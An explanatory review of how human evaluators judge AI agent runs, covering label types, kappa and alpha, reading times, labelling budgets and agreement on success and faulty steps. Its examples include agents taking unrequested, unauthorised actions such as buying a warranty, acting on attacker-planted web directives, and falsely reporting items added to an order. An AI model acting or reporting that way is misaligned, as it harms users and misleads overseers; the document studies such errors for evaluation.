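# Speed, agreement and error rates of human evaluators rating AI agent actions

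## What evaluators judge and how their judgements are compared

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a computer. It reads a web page or a file, chooses an action such as a click or a command, looks at the result and chooses again, until it stops. Human evaluators, whom many papers call annotators, raters, labellers or reviewers, read the record of such a run and judge it. Developers use these judgements to score agents, check automatic judges and train new agents, so it matters how long a judgement takes, how often two evaluators agree and how often they are wrong.

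### One purchase, four questions

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a particular pair of headphones from an online shop. The agent (1) searches for the model, (2) opens the product page, (3) puts the headphones in the cart, (4) clicks "add" on a pop-up offering a two-year warranty, and (5) places the order. The headphones arrive, but the user has also paid for a warranty they didn't ask for.

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) separates success from side effects. For each of 1,302 web-agent runs, an expert answered separate questions about whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and whether it went round in a loop. An agent that buys extra products gets the side-effect flag whether or not it completed its task, so a run that bought the requested headphones and an unrequested warranty could still count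 as a success.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) instead have evaluators ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume such a user would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for an unrequested warranty. The headphones run can therefore be a success with a side effect under one set of guidelines and a failure under the other, even if no evaluator makes a mistake.

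Identifying the faulty step is a separate judgement, and evaluators who must name only one may split between steps 4 and 5. Step 4 is the obvious candidate, but a careful agent would have read the cart total before paying, and it could still have removed the warranty until step 5. Rosset and colleagues built an AI system that tries to list every failure point in a run, whereas AgentRx, an earlier system they describe, looks for a single critical failure step.

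Evaluators also judge whether the user permitted each action. The instruction to buy covers paying for the headphones but not the warranty. Had the user asked the agent to fill the cart and wait, step 5 would have overstepped even with no warranty in the cart. Rosset and colleagues call the boundary of a transaction a "critical point", and they count it as an error either to cross it without permission or to stop there when the user had given permission. An agent that halts at the checkout after an instruction to buy has therefore failed, even though it has caused no side effects.

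### Kinds of label

A trajectory is the full record of a run, made up of the instruction, the actions, what the agent saw, and any reasoning shown. Lù and colleagues write the part after the instruction as a sequence o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ, where each o is an observation of the browser, each r is the agent's stated reason for an action, and each a is the action itself. A step is one action and its result.

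An outcome label is a judgement of whether the agent had achieved the goal by the end of the run. A process label is a judgement of how well or how properly it acted along the way. The two can differ when something outside the agent's control prevents success. If an agent is asked to buy headphones that are sold out, and it reports this and stops, Rosset and colleagues give it full process credit but mark the outcome as a failure. They base the process label on a rubric, a list of criteria each worth a fixed number of points. The score is the points earned divided by the points available, leaving out any criterion whose condition never arose, and a score of 0.8 or more counts as a process success. An agent that causes an unrequested side effect almost always fails on outcome but loses only some of the process points.

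*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) attaches process labels to single steps. To count as aligned, an action must serve the user's instruction rather than some other directive, such as one that an attacker has planted in a web page. It must also have no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and an observer must be able to see how it contributes, directly or indirectly, to the task. The action need not be competent, so a search for the headphones under a misspelt name is aligned even though it finds nothing. The click on the warranty is misaligned, although it worked. The labels apply to proposed actions, before any result exists, because the aim is to stop a bad action in time.

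Other datasets have labels only for whole runs. *ATBench* (2026), a collection of agent runs for testing safety judgements, has one label per run, safe or unsafe, and none for individual steps. An "unsafe" label on the headphones run would not show which click caused the problem.

Researchers measure an evaluator's accuracy against a reference label that they treat as correct, so the result depends on which reference they choose. Lù and colleagues used labels from experts, who discussed their disagreements until they had settled them. Ning and colleagues used the majority vote of three evaluators. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Reward Agent*, used a script for each of their 321 desktop runs, which inspected the computer's state after the run had ended. Scripts can be too rigid. Those that come with common web benchmarks marked as successful only 55.9% of the runs that Lù and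 colleagues' experts had called successful.

### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest comparison of two evaluators is percent agreement, the share of items on which they give the same label. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons why percent agreement cannot be compared across studies. First, chance agreement depends on the number of labels. Two people who pick at random between two labels will agree half the time, but with three labels they will agree only a third of the time. Chance agreement is therefore higher for a yes-or-no question about success than for the scheme of Ning and colleagues, whose evaluators chose between "aligned" and three kinds of misalignment. Second, labels are seldom equally common. If nearly every run is harmless, two evaluators who label runs harmless by default, hardly reading them, will agree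 on nearly every run.

Cohen's kappa, which applies to two evaluators who label the same items, corrects for both:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The term p_o is the observed agreement, which is percent agreement written as a proportion. The term p_e is the agreement expected by chance. It is calculated by multiplying, for each label, the share of items to which the first evaluator gave that label by the share to which the second did, then adding up the products. The numerator is then the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when the evaluators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often.

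If two evaluators agree on 90 of 100 runs and each marks half the runs as failures, then p_e = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. If they look for violations instead, and each flags five runs with no run flagged by both, they still agree on the 90 runs that neither flagged. But p_e = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and kappa = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. The table adds two cases in between, and percent agreement is 90% in every row.

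| Runs each evaluator flags, of 100 | Runs both flag | Expected agreement (p_e) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 18 | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

The balance of labels varies between real collections of agent runs. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) lists six sets of agent trajectories for safety research, in which the share of unsafe runs ranges from about 18% (369 of 2,075) to 53% (1,215 of 2,293). Because kappa depends on this balance, equally careful evaluators could get quite different kappas on those two sets. The balance also depends partly on how the set was built. Of the 2,264 steps that Ning and colleagues had labelled, 1,000 were misaligned, because they kept attacked runs only where the attack had succeeded and inserted deviations into harmless runs. Such events are much rarer in ordinary runs. Across three web benchmarks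 and two agents, the AI system of Rosset and colleagues found at most 0.02 side-effect errors per trajectory, or two per hundred runs.

With labels that rare, kappa can be zero or undefined even when raw agreement is high. If only one evaluator gives every item the same label, p_o equals p_e and kappa is zero. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms in social media commentary, reports such zeros despite high raw agreement where one annotator had used only the dominant label. If both evaluators give every item the same label, p_e is 1 and kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. This happened when Shi and colleagues compared human labels with those of an AI judge, a language model that gives a verdict on a trajectory. In their sample of 15 tasks in the Chrome browser, the human reviewers and the AI judge marked every run as a failure.

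Kappa and percent agreement can move in opposite directions. When evaluators in the study by Rosset and colleagues judged the same runs again after seeing an AI judge's verdict, their percent agreement on outcomes rose but their kappa fell. The published figures imply that expected agreement rose from about 0.53 to about 0.63. Most of the changed labels went from success to failure, which probably made the labels more lopsided.

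Some researchers treat a low kappa under such conditions as an artefact. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends reporting raw agreement alongside kappa, which helps to distinguish inconsistent judging from the effect of extreme imbalance. This is sound advice, but the low kappa is still meaningful. In the bottom row of the table, the two evaluators did not flag a single violation in common, and the 90% agreement does not show this. A stronger objection to kappa is that so few runs determine its value. If the evaluators had still flagged five runs each but had one in common, kappa would have been about 0.16, and with two in common, about 0.37. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends reporting a confidence interval with every coefficient, and for rare violations the interval will be wide.

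### More than two evaluators

Projects often divide the work among a team, so that nobody labels every item. Krippendorff's alpha can still measure agreement when labels are missing. It is one minus the ratio of the disagreement observed within items to the disagreement expected if the labels had been assigned to items at random. Again, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example with four observers and twelve items, in which 7 of the 48 possible labels are missing. An item with only one label is excluded because there is nothing to compare it with, and the rest give an alpha of 0.743. Alpha can also treat some disagreements as worse than others, which is useful when evaluators give scores, since a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

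Alpha and kappa give similar values when two evaluators sort items into unordered categories. They differ slightly even when no labels are missing, although James calls them mathematically equivalent in that case. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each evaluator uses each label, while alpha pools both evaluators' labels and corrects for small samples. In Krippendorff's smallest example, two observers agree on six of ten items, which gives an alpha of 0.095 and a kappa of 0.091. The difference hardly matters in practice, though it can grow when one evaluator is much stricter than the other.

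Studies of agents also report Fleiss' kappa and Gwet's AC1. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among three or more evaluators, provided that each item receives the same number of labels. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement with a different formula and is more stable when one label dominates, so it usually gives a higher score than kappa when violations are rare.

### Agreement is not accuracy

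All of these measures show whether two evaluators give the same answer, not whether that answer is correct. For example, two evaluators of the headphones run could both miss the warranty line in the order confirmation and write "no side effects". They would agree completely and both be wrong. Artstein and Poesio note that agreement is necessary for valid labels but does not ensure them, since two observers may share a prejudice. James notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement, and that low agreement may reflect a real ambiguity in the material, like the two readings of "success" above. Disagreement can still reveal error, because when two evaluators split on a yes-or-no question with one correct answer, one of them must be wrong.

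Measuring accuracy requires a reference label. A false acceptance approves a run or action that the reference label marks as a failure or violation, and a false rejection turns down one that it marks as acceptable. The comparison by Shi and colleagues, which tested an AI judge against human labels, shows why a single figure is not enough. Human reviewers labelled 29 of 100 runs as successes and 71 as failures. The AI judge accepted none of the 71 failures and rejected 6 of the 29 successes. Agreement was 94% and kappa was 0.84, but neither figure shows that every error was a false rejection.

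Most papers report these errors as false positives and false negatives, but "positive" can mean either a success or a violation. In *AgentDoG* (2026), which presents a safety monitor for agents, a false positive is a safe trajectory that the monitor flags as unsafe. Rosset and colleagues use the term for a failed run that is counted as a success.

| Source | "Positive" means | A false positive is a |
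|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | successful run | false acceptance |
| Rosset and colleagues | successful run | false acceptance |
| Ning and colleagues | misaligned action | false rejection |
| *AgentDoG* | unsafe run | false rejection |

An error rate also depends on its denominator. Suppose that 10 of 100 runs are failures, and an evaluator approves 2 of them along with all 90 good runs. The evaluator has approved 20% of the failures, but only about 2% of the approvals (2 of 92) are mistaken. Both figures are correct, and either could be reported as an error rate.

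Whether a false acceptance or a false rejection does more harm depends on how the label is used. In a benchmark, false acceptances raise the agent's score and false rejections lower it, so the two can cancel out and leave a plausible total. When human labels are the reference for testing an AI judge, an evaluator's mistake can make a correct judgement count as an error. In training, the label becomes a reward or determines which runs a model learns from. Lù and colleagues scored AI judges mainly by precision, the share of approved runs that were successes, with one such training method in mind. In that method, developers fine-tune a model only on runs that a judge has approved, so every false acceptance adds a failed run to the examples the model learns to imitate.

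## How long a judgement takes

Careful reading would keep some failed runs out of the training data, but it is slow. Published times for reading and labelling one agent run are mostly between 8 and 40 minutes, and checking the label can take longer than writing it.

Evaluators had an easier job in early work on learning from human feedback. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people compare short video clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. Evaluators could watch both clips in full and needed little else to decide. The record of a web or coding agent today may run to hundreds of messages, and an early mistake may have no visible effect until the end.

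### Published times

For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging reviewed 148 records of agent runs. Some records came from agents answering questions in GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and other tools, and the rest from agents working on software faults in SWE-bench. The annotators checked every call to a model or tool and recorded each error's type, its impact and the evidence for it. They also scored each run from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including reliability and security.

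*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar task. Three experts marked whether each step of 289 failed runs contributed to the failure. They also explained each faulty step and wrote what the agent should have done instead.

The three data scientists in *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) had the narrower task of checking errors that AI judges had already flagged in customer-support and data-science runs. They decided whether each flag was right, right about the place but wrong about the reason, or mistaken. Reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) checked the work of industrial-maintenance agents for hallucinations, meaning claims or actions that the task and the evidence did not support.

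Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the Who&When dataset from 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Three experts named the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The longest time per item comes from *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026), in which experts received an agent's source code and traces and two sets of plans and code for evaluating that agent, then chose the better set.

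| Material | Question | Evaluators | Aids | Minutes per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badave and colleagues: industrial-maintenance runs | Is there a hallucination, of what type, where and why? | Reviewers from universities and industry | AI verdict in the same file, which they were to ignore at first | 8–12 |
| In and colleagues: runs of about 8 steps | Which steps contributed to the failure, and what would have been better? | Three experts | None, by design | 14 |
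| In and colleagues: runs of about 33 steps | Same | Same | Same | 31 |
| Pisupati and colleagues: customer-support runs | Is each flagged error real, and is the explanation right? | Three data scientists with over 10 years' experience | AI judges' flags and explanations | 20 |
| Pisupati and colleagues: data-science runs | Same | Same | Same | 30 |
| Zhang and colleagues: failed multi-agent runs | Which agent and which step caused the failure? | Three experts on AI agents | Written guidelines | 23–30 at most |
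| Deshpande and colleagues: GAIA | What errors are there, of what type and impact? | Four annotators with software expertise | List of error types | 30 |
| Deshpande and colleagues: SWE-bench | Same | Same | Same | 40 |
| Zhou and colleagues: two sets of evaluation plans and code | Which is better on each of five criteria? | Three engineers with at least 3 years' experience | Comparison rubrics | 68 |

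For Who&When, Zhang and colleagues give only each expert's total hours, which were 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2. In the first round the experts split the 184 logs equally, so each read about 61, which works out at 30, 30 and 23 minutes per log. They then discussed all the labels that any of them had marked as uncertain, and each went through another's labels. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the hours include this later work. If the hours do, and each expert read a second batch of 61 logs, a reading took at most 11 to 15 minutes on average.

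The average also combines two very different groups of logs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that 126 logs have at most ten turns, while the other 58 average 52 turns and reach 130. The longer logs come from an agent system called Magentic-One. Zhang and colleagues used only 30 of its GAIA runs and left out the rest because such long logs were too complex to annotate. The hours they report therefore understate the time it would have taken to label every failure.

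### Working time and checking time

Some published times cover a single reading, while others include all later work on the label. Deshpande and colleagues report that annotation alone took 30 minutes for a GAIA record and 40 for a SWE-bench record. Machine-learning researchers then verified the labels in four rounds of about 20 minutes each, bringing the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. In a sample of 63 records, the reviewers revised between 5% and 6% of the spans.

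Pisupati and colleagues cite *TRAIL* for the claim that a SWE-bench run takes about two hours to annotate, but that figure includes verification. Annotation alone takes a third of that time.

A project's total hours can mislead in the same way. The 346 expert-hours that In and colleagues report for 289 runs come to 72 minutes per run, but three people read every run, so one reading averaged 24 minutes. *OSReward* (2026), a dataset of computer-use runs, took roughly 800 human hours. That figure covers three independent labels per run, a further review of disagreements and a second check of the hard cases, so it does not show how long one judgement takes.

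The time per item leaves out training, which adds a smaller amount of time. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, each expert had a two-hour session with five practice items before starting. Spread over the 40 comparisons each expert made, the session adds three minutes to the 68 minutes per comparison.

### Why whole runs take so long

The most direct evidence on length comes from In and colleagues, who had the same three experts read two groups of runs. The longer runs had about four times as many steps and took a little over twice as long to judge. If time rises linearly between the two averages, each extra step adds about 40 seconds to a base of roughly nine minutes per run, which includes tasks such as understanding what the agent was asked to do. This estimate is rough because the dataset mixes two kinds of agent system, and length may not be the only difference between the groups. Time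 also rose more slowly than length in *TRAIL*, where SWE-bench records averaged about 33 spans and GAIA records about 8, but the SWE-bench records took only a third longer.

Annotators can save time by judging several runs of the same task, because they learn the task only once. In *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents, each annotator took a task together with all the runs that 15 combinations of model and agent software had produced for it. This also let the annotator compare different attempts.

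Another reason time rises more slowly than length is that evaluators do not read everything. The shortest SWE-bench file in *TRAIL* contains about 120,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Reading it all in 40 minutes would require a speed of 3,000 tokens a minute, which nobody can manage. Much of the file is probably repetition and formatting, but the evaluator still has to decide what to skip.

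Failed runs by search agents are also long, averaging 73 messages and 65,100 tokens in *SearchAuditor* (2026). At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, both rules of thumb, reading one in full would take more than three hours. The researchers judged this too slow and had an AI model suggest where the errors might be before a person looked.

Less than half of the pages an agent visits may matter to its answer. *HANSEL* (2026), a tool for checking web agents, uses a language model to pick out the relevant pages. Over 96 tasks, it cut 497 visited pages to 227. It missed about 14% of the pages the researchers judged relevant, so an evaluator who reads only its selection saves time but doesn't see those pages.

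Sometimes the log does not contain the answer. When an agent in Who&When failed to find a fact on the web, the experts had to visit the sites themselves to check whether it was there. Logs can also be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a participant believed an agent's report that it had added three items to a food order, but the browser showed only two. *CodeTracer* gave its annotators the reference solution and access to the environment where the agent's code had run, so they could settle such doubts. Deshpande and colleagues did no outside checking, which they note would have added to their times.

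The number of questions also matters, though probably less than the amount of reading. Zhou and colleagues told their experts to allow 15 to 20 minutes for studying the agent and 20 to 30 for each of the two sets of plans and code, a total of 55 to 80 minutes before the first of the five verdicts. The measured average was 68 minutes, so if the experts kept to the schedule, deciding took little time. Written answers take longer. The annotations in *TRAIL* averaged about 1,100 tokens for a GAIA record and 1,700 for SWE-bench. Some of this was evidence copied from the log, but writing must still have taken a fair part of the 30 or 40 minutes.

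Finding errors takes longer than confirming them. To say that a run contains no error, an evaluator has to read all of it, whereas an evaluator checking a flag can begin at the flagged step. Pisupati and colleagues showed their annotators only runs that AI judges had flagged at least once, because the other runs would have required the more laborious search for unflagged errors. Their labels therefore measure how often the judges' flags were right but reveal little about the errors the judges missed.

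How much time the AI's suggestions save is unclear. The 20 to 30 minutes in *Counsel* are not far below the 30 to 40 in *TRAIL*, and the two projects used different runs. Confirming an error may still require reading most of the log, since whether a step was wrong often depends on what came before it. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), which covers 1,794 coding runs with more than 63,000 steps, an AI model drafted the annotations because manual work alone would have cost too much, but two people still reviewed each complete run. None of these projects reports timing the same runs with and without the AI's suggestions.

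### Are slower judgements more accurate?

A long reading time may mean that the evaluator was careful or that the run was hard, and the two are difficult to separate because time depends so much on the run. The UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 records of agents attempting cybersecurity tasks and found that those with fewer than 100 messages tended to be successes. Failures were longer, so evaluators would spend more time on them however careful they were. The annotation projects in the table don't show which explanation applies, because they report average times without matching the time spent on each item to the accuracy of its label.

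In a user study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 employees of a technology company judged whether a web agent's answers were correct. They used three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Wrong answers: mean time | Wrong answers: judged correctly | Right answers: mean time | Right answers: judged correctly |
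|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 427 s | 39% | 320 s | 92% |
| Text with links | 294 s | 52% | 574 s | 83% |
| Checklist | 542 s | 65% | 492 s | 100% |

Overall, participants were slowest with the checklist (525 seconds, against 390 for each of the other two summaries) and also most accurate (77%, against 57% and 63%). More time did not always go with better accuracy, however. On wrong answers, participants spent over two minutes longer with the flowchart than with the linked text and caught fewer errors. Some of the differences may come from the tasks, because each summary had its own three. The times include thinking aloud and typing answers, so they are a poor guide to how long the judgement itself took.

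In a later study of 12 people, the same researchers tested an interface based on the checklist. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy rose by 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain or loss in accuracy.

Eight participants answered 93% of questions correctly with *AgentGUI* (2026), a display for following long agent runs, and 80% without it. With the display, they were also 59 seconds faster on questions about how the agent had spent its time and 74 seconds faster on questions about the files it had produced. Participants could look up the answers to these factual questions, which is easier than deciding whether a run succeeded.

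Together these results suggest that a better display can remove the time evaluators waste searching without making them less accurate. They do not show that evaluators can work faster with the same display and stay as accurate. To test that, researchers would have to give different people different time limits for the same runs and score their answers against reference labels. *HANSEL* gave all 14 participants the same limit of five minutes per task. Until someone runs such a test, a long reading time is better evidence that a run is hard than that its label is reliable. A project that records reading times could use them to choose runs for a second reading.

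### A budget for 10,000 runs

Labelling 10,000 runs once, at 20 minutes each, takes about 3,333 hours, or 83 forty-hour weeks for one person, before any checking. The table adds the time for some checking procedures. It assumes that a second or third reading also takes 20 minutes, except in the last row, which uses the full *TRAIL* time for a GAIA record.

| Procedure | Average minutes per run | Hours for 10,000 runs |
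|---|---|---|
| One reading | 20 | 3,333 |
| One reading, and a second for 15% of runs | 23 | 3,833 |
| Two readings | 40 | 6,667 |
| Two readings, and a third where they disagree (say 15%) | 43 | 7,167 |
| One annotation and four rounds of verification, as in *TRAIL* | 110 | 18,333 |

*CodeTracer* followed the second procedure and had two people label a random 15% of its runs. The extra labelling takes 500 hours and shows how often evaluators disagree, but it does not correct any errors in the other 8,500 runs.

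Deshpande and colleagues paid their annotators $12.66 per record. At that rate, annotating 10,000 records would cost $126,600, not including the researchers' verification.

Few projects at this scale read everything. The UK AI Security Institute had 6,390 records, many longer than 10,000 words, and reading them all at 20 minutes each would have taken 2,130 hours. Its staff instead read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks, then used keyword searches and language models to look for the same problems elsewhere. A developer with 3,333 hours for human labelling can get one label each for 10,000 runs, two each for 5,000, or the full *TRAIL* procedure for about 1,800.

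## Agreement on success, on faulty steps and on when to intervene

Having a second evaluator read every run doubles the cost and is most useful where evaluators often disagree. How often they disagree depends on the question. Two evaluators usually agree on whether an agent succeeded. They agree less on how well it worked, and less still on which step caused a long run to fail. In one small study, evaluators hardly agreed at all on when to intervene.

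### Success

In most projects that measured it, two evaluators gave the same verdict on success for about nine runs in ten.

Six experts who research web agents evaluated the runs for Lù and colleagues. One expert answered the three questions about success, side effects and loops for each run, and could open the website when the screenshots were unclear. A second expert labelled only the runs by an agent based on GPT-4o on WebArena, a benchmark of six self-hosted websites, including a shop and a forum. On those runs, the two success labels matched 89.3% of the time. Rosset and colleagues quote this figure as the human agreement for the dataset, but it covers only one of four models, one of five benchmarks and one of three questions.

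*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on a broader set of 931 runs, taken from six benchmarks for agents that operate Android phones and involving 59 apps. Two to four of nine graduate students labelled each run independently, and could replay it as a video or go through it one screenshot at a time. On average, pairs of students agreed on whether a run succeeded 88.4% of the time.

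*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement, on desktop tasks that take about 60 steps and mostly involve several applications. Ten graduate students in AI marked each item of a task's rubric as passed or failed, and a run counted as complete only if it passed every item. For three of the six agents, a second student independently labelled 30% of the runs. Agreement on completion was 89.2% to 98.6%, with a kappa of 0.77 to 0.88. The appendix makes clear that these figures apply only to completion, but the main text gives them beside its account of how the students found the step where each run went wrong, so a reader could easily mistake them for agreement on the faulty step.

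The lowest figure comes from CUAVerifierBench, a dataset that Rosset and colleagues built to test AI judges. In-house experts labelled 140 of its runs, and outside contractors labelled the other 106, in which Fara-7B, a small model for operating a browser, attempted tasks on live websites from the Online-Mind2Web benchmark. The contractors first practised on ten runs with reference labels. They then worked independently, using the task, the run and a list of rubric criteria without scores, before seeing the AI judge's verdict. Rosset and colleagues compared two contractors' labels for 103 of the 106 runs. The contractors agreed on the outcome of 82 runs, or 79.6%, with a kappa of 0.57.

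| Source and runs | Evaluators | Percent agreement | Expected agreement (p_e) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: OpenCUA-72B | Graduate students in AI | 98.6 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Hu and colleagues: Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Same | 97.7 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Hu and colleagues: EvoCUA-32B | Same | 89.2 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Lù and colleagues: GPT-4o on WebArena | Web-agent researchers | 89.3 | Not given | Not given |
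| Wang and colleagues: phone agents | Graduate students | 88.4 | About 0.50 | About 0.77 |
| Rosset and colleagues: Fara-7B | Outside contractors | 79.6 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Where a paper gives both percent agreement (p_o) and kappa, the expected agreement is p_e = (p_o − kappa) / (1 − kappa). The row for Wang and colleagues is an estimate from their final labels, 52.8% of which are successes.

Differences in the share of runs judged complete explain most of the spread in the first three rows. OpenCUA-72B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rarely finished a task, so two students could agree on most runs just by marking nearly all of them as failed. EvoCUA-32B finished more often, which made chance agreement much lower. Hu and colleagues also report an F1 score, which here is the share of "complete" verdicts that the other student matched. It varies only from 0.85 to 0.89, so the students were about equally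 consistent for all three agents when they judged a run complete.

The 89.3% agreement on WebArena may also be partly due to failures that were easy to judge. Rosset and colleagues count 356 successes among all 1,302 runs, or 27%. If the runs with two labels had the same balance, agreement expected by chance would be 60% and kappa about 0.73. More than half of the 1,302 runs reached the step limit before the agent had stopped, and the experts marked 94% of these as failures, which is usually an easy judgment when a run breaks off mid-task.

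Balance does not explain the low kappa in CUAVerifierBench. Expected agreement was the same as for EvoCUA-32B, but the contractors disagreed on about twice the share of runs. Agreement on web tasks is not always this low. Rosset and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.70 for human evaluators on 300 tasks from WebVoyager, another web benchmark.

One likely reason is that the two groups answered different questions. The students working for Hu and colleagues checked a list of requirements, whereas the contractors had to decide whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a restaurant booking through resy.com and gets one through opentable.com. In their guidelines, they assume that most users care about the table and not the website, unless they have indicated otherwise. But an evaluator could easily think that the user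 did so by mentioning resy.com.

The evaluators may also matter, since contractors with ten practice runs probably knew less about how web agents fail than researchers who study them. No project changed the question, the tasks or the evaluators one at a time, so the published figures don't show how much each contributes. The sample of 103 runs is also small, so the 95% confidence interval around a kappa of 0.57 extends from roughly 0.4 to 0.7.

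### Outcome and process on the same runs

CUAVerifierBench allows a more direct comparison, because the same contractors judged the same runs on both outcome and process. For process, they gave a yes-or-no verdict and a rubric score. Rosset and colleagues converted the score into a second yes-or-no label using their usual pass mark of 0.8.

| Judgement | Runs in dispute, of 103 | Percent agreement | Kappa |
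|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 21 | 79.6 | 0.57 |
| Process, direct verdict | 28 | 72.8 | 0.45 |
| Process, score of 0.8 or more | 32 | 68.9 | 0.36 |

Expected agreement was between 0.50 and 0.53 in all three rows, so the kappas for process were lower because the contractors disagreed more, not because the label balance changed. They disagreed even though both could see the same rubric criteria.

The pass mark accounts for some of the disputes. Two contractors' scores for the same run differed by 0.21 on average, or about two points on a ten-point rubric. Scores of 0.7 and 0.9 both describe a mostly competent run, but only the 0.9 passes. The pass mark cannot explain all of the disputes, because the contractors still disagreed more about process than outcome when they gave a direct verdict.

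To judge process, evaluators must also consider what the agent could have done. Rosset and colleagues excuse an agent that finds the requested headphones sold out, but they deduct points if it gives up after a single failed attempt. If an agent tries only one shop, two evaluators can agree that the user has no headphones, but one may give full credit for process while the other deducts points because the agent never tried a second shop.

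The contrast between outcome and process rests on only seven to eleven extra disputes in 103 runs, but the AI judge that Rosset and colleagues built also agreed with the human labels less on process than on outcome. Its kappa with the in-house experts' labels was 0.59 on process and 0.64 on outcome, and its kappa with the contractors' labels was 0.43 on process and 0.58 on outcome.

### The faulty step

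A developer who wants to repair an agent needs to know where a failed run went wrong. For their Who&When dataset, Zhang and colleagues define the answer with a thought experiment. A mistake is decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and the later actions been adjusted to fit. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, let τ be the run as it happened, and let τ(t) be the same run with step t corrected. The faulty step t* is then

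t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0 }

If several mistakes are decisive, the minimum picks the earliest.

Other datasets use different definitions, as the table shows. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 220 failed runs from three agent systems, two of which also appear in Who&When. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different team than Who&When, contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. The three experts who labelled the dataset of In and colleagues could mark as many steps as they liked, rather than a single faulty step.

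| Source | Which step evaluators look for | Result before any discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (Who&When) | Earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run | Each expert marked 15–30% of their own labels as uncertain |
| Chen and colleagues | Earliest point at which failure became inevitable | Alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues (*LongRCA Bench*) | Earliest step that introduced a decisive error nobody repaired | Same role in 66.1% of pairs, same step in 40.3%, within five steps in 50.3% |
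| In and colleagues | Every step that contributed to the failure | Of all marked steps, one expert alone marked 56.1%, two marked 27.8% and all three marked 16.2% |

The Who&When figure is the share of logs about which an expert was uncertain, which amounts to between 9 and 18 logs per expert. It doesn't measure disagreement, because only one expert read each log in the first round. The share of disputed logs could be higher, since an expert can be certain of an answer that a colleague would reject.

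The alphas from Chen and colleagues measure agreement between three people with at least a year's experience of building and debugging such systems. But they say they divided the runs evenly among the three, and they do not state how many runs more than one person labelled, so the alphas could rest on a small part of the 220 runs.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues give the most detailed account. Their evaluators were 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science, who typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on a run. An AI model summarised each stage to help the students follow the run, but did not suggest the cause. Two or three students labelled each of 294 of the main-round runs, which gives 310 pairs of labels to compare.

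Some of the 66.1% agreement on the role (an agent's job within its team, such as planner or verifier) would be expected by chance, because a run has only two to seven roles and some are blamed much more often than others. If the 294 runs resemble the whole dataset, two students would agree on the role about 30% of the time by chance, which puts kappa at about 0.5. Chance should matter much less for the 40.3% agreement on the exact step, because there are so many steps to choose from.

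When two students disagreed about the faulty step, their choices were usually far apart. Of the 310 pairs, 185 chose different steps; 31 of these chose steps within five of each other, and 118 chose steps more than 20 apart. The median distance between steps was zero for pairs that blamed the same role and 42 for pairs that blamed different roles. Most of the large gaps therefore come from students blaming different events rather than placing the same event slightly differently.

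Practice may have improved agreement. In a calibration round on 100 runs, the same students agreed on the exact step in only 24.7% of pairs and on the role in 53.7%. Afterwards, they changed how they searched the logs and recorded evidence, while the definition stayed the same. The runs also differed, so practice may not explain all of the improvement.

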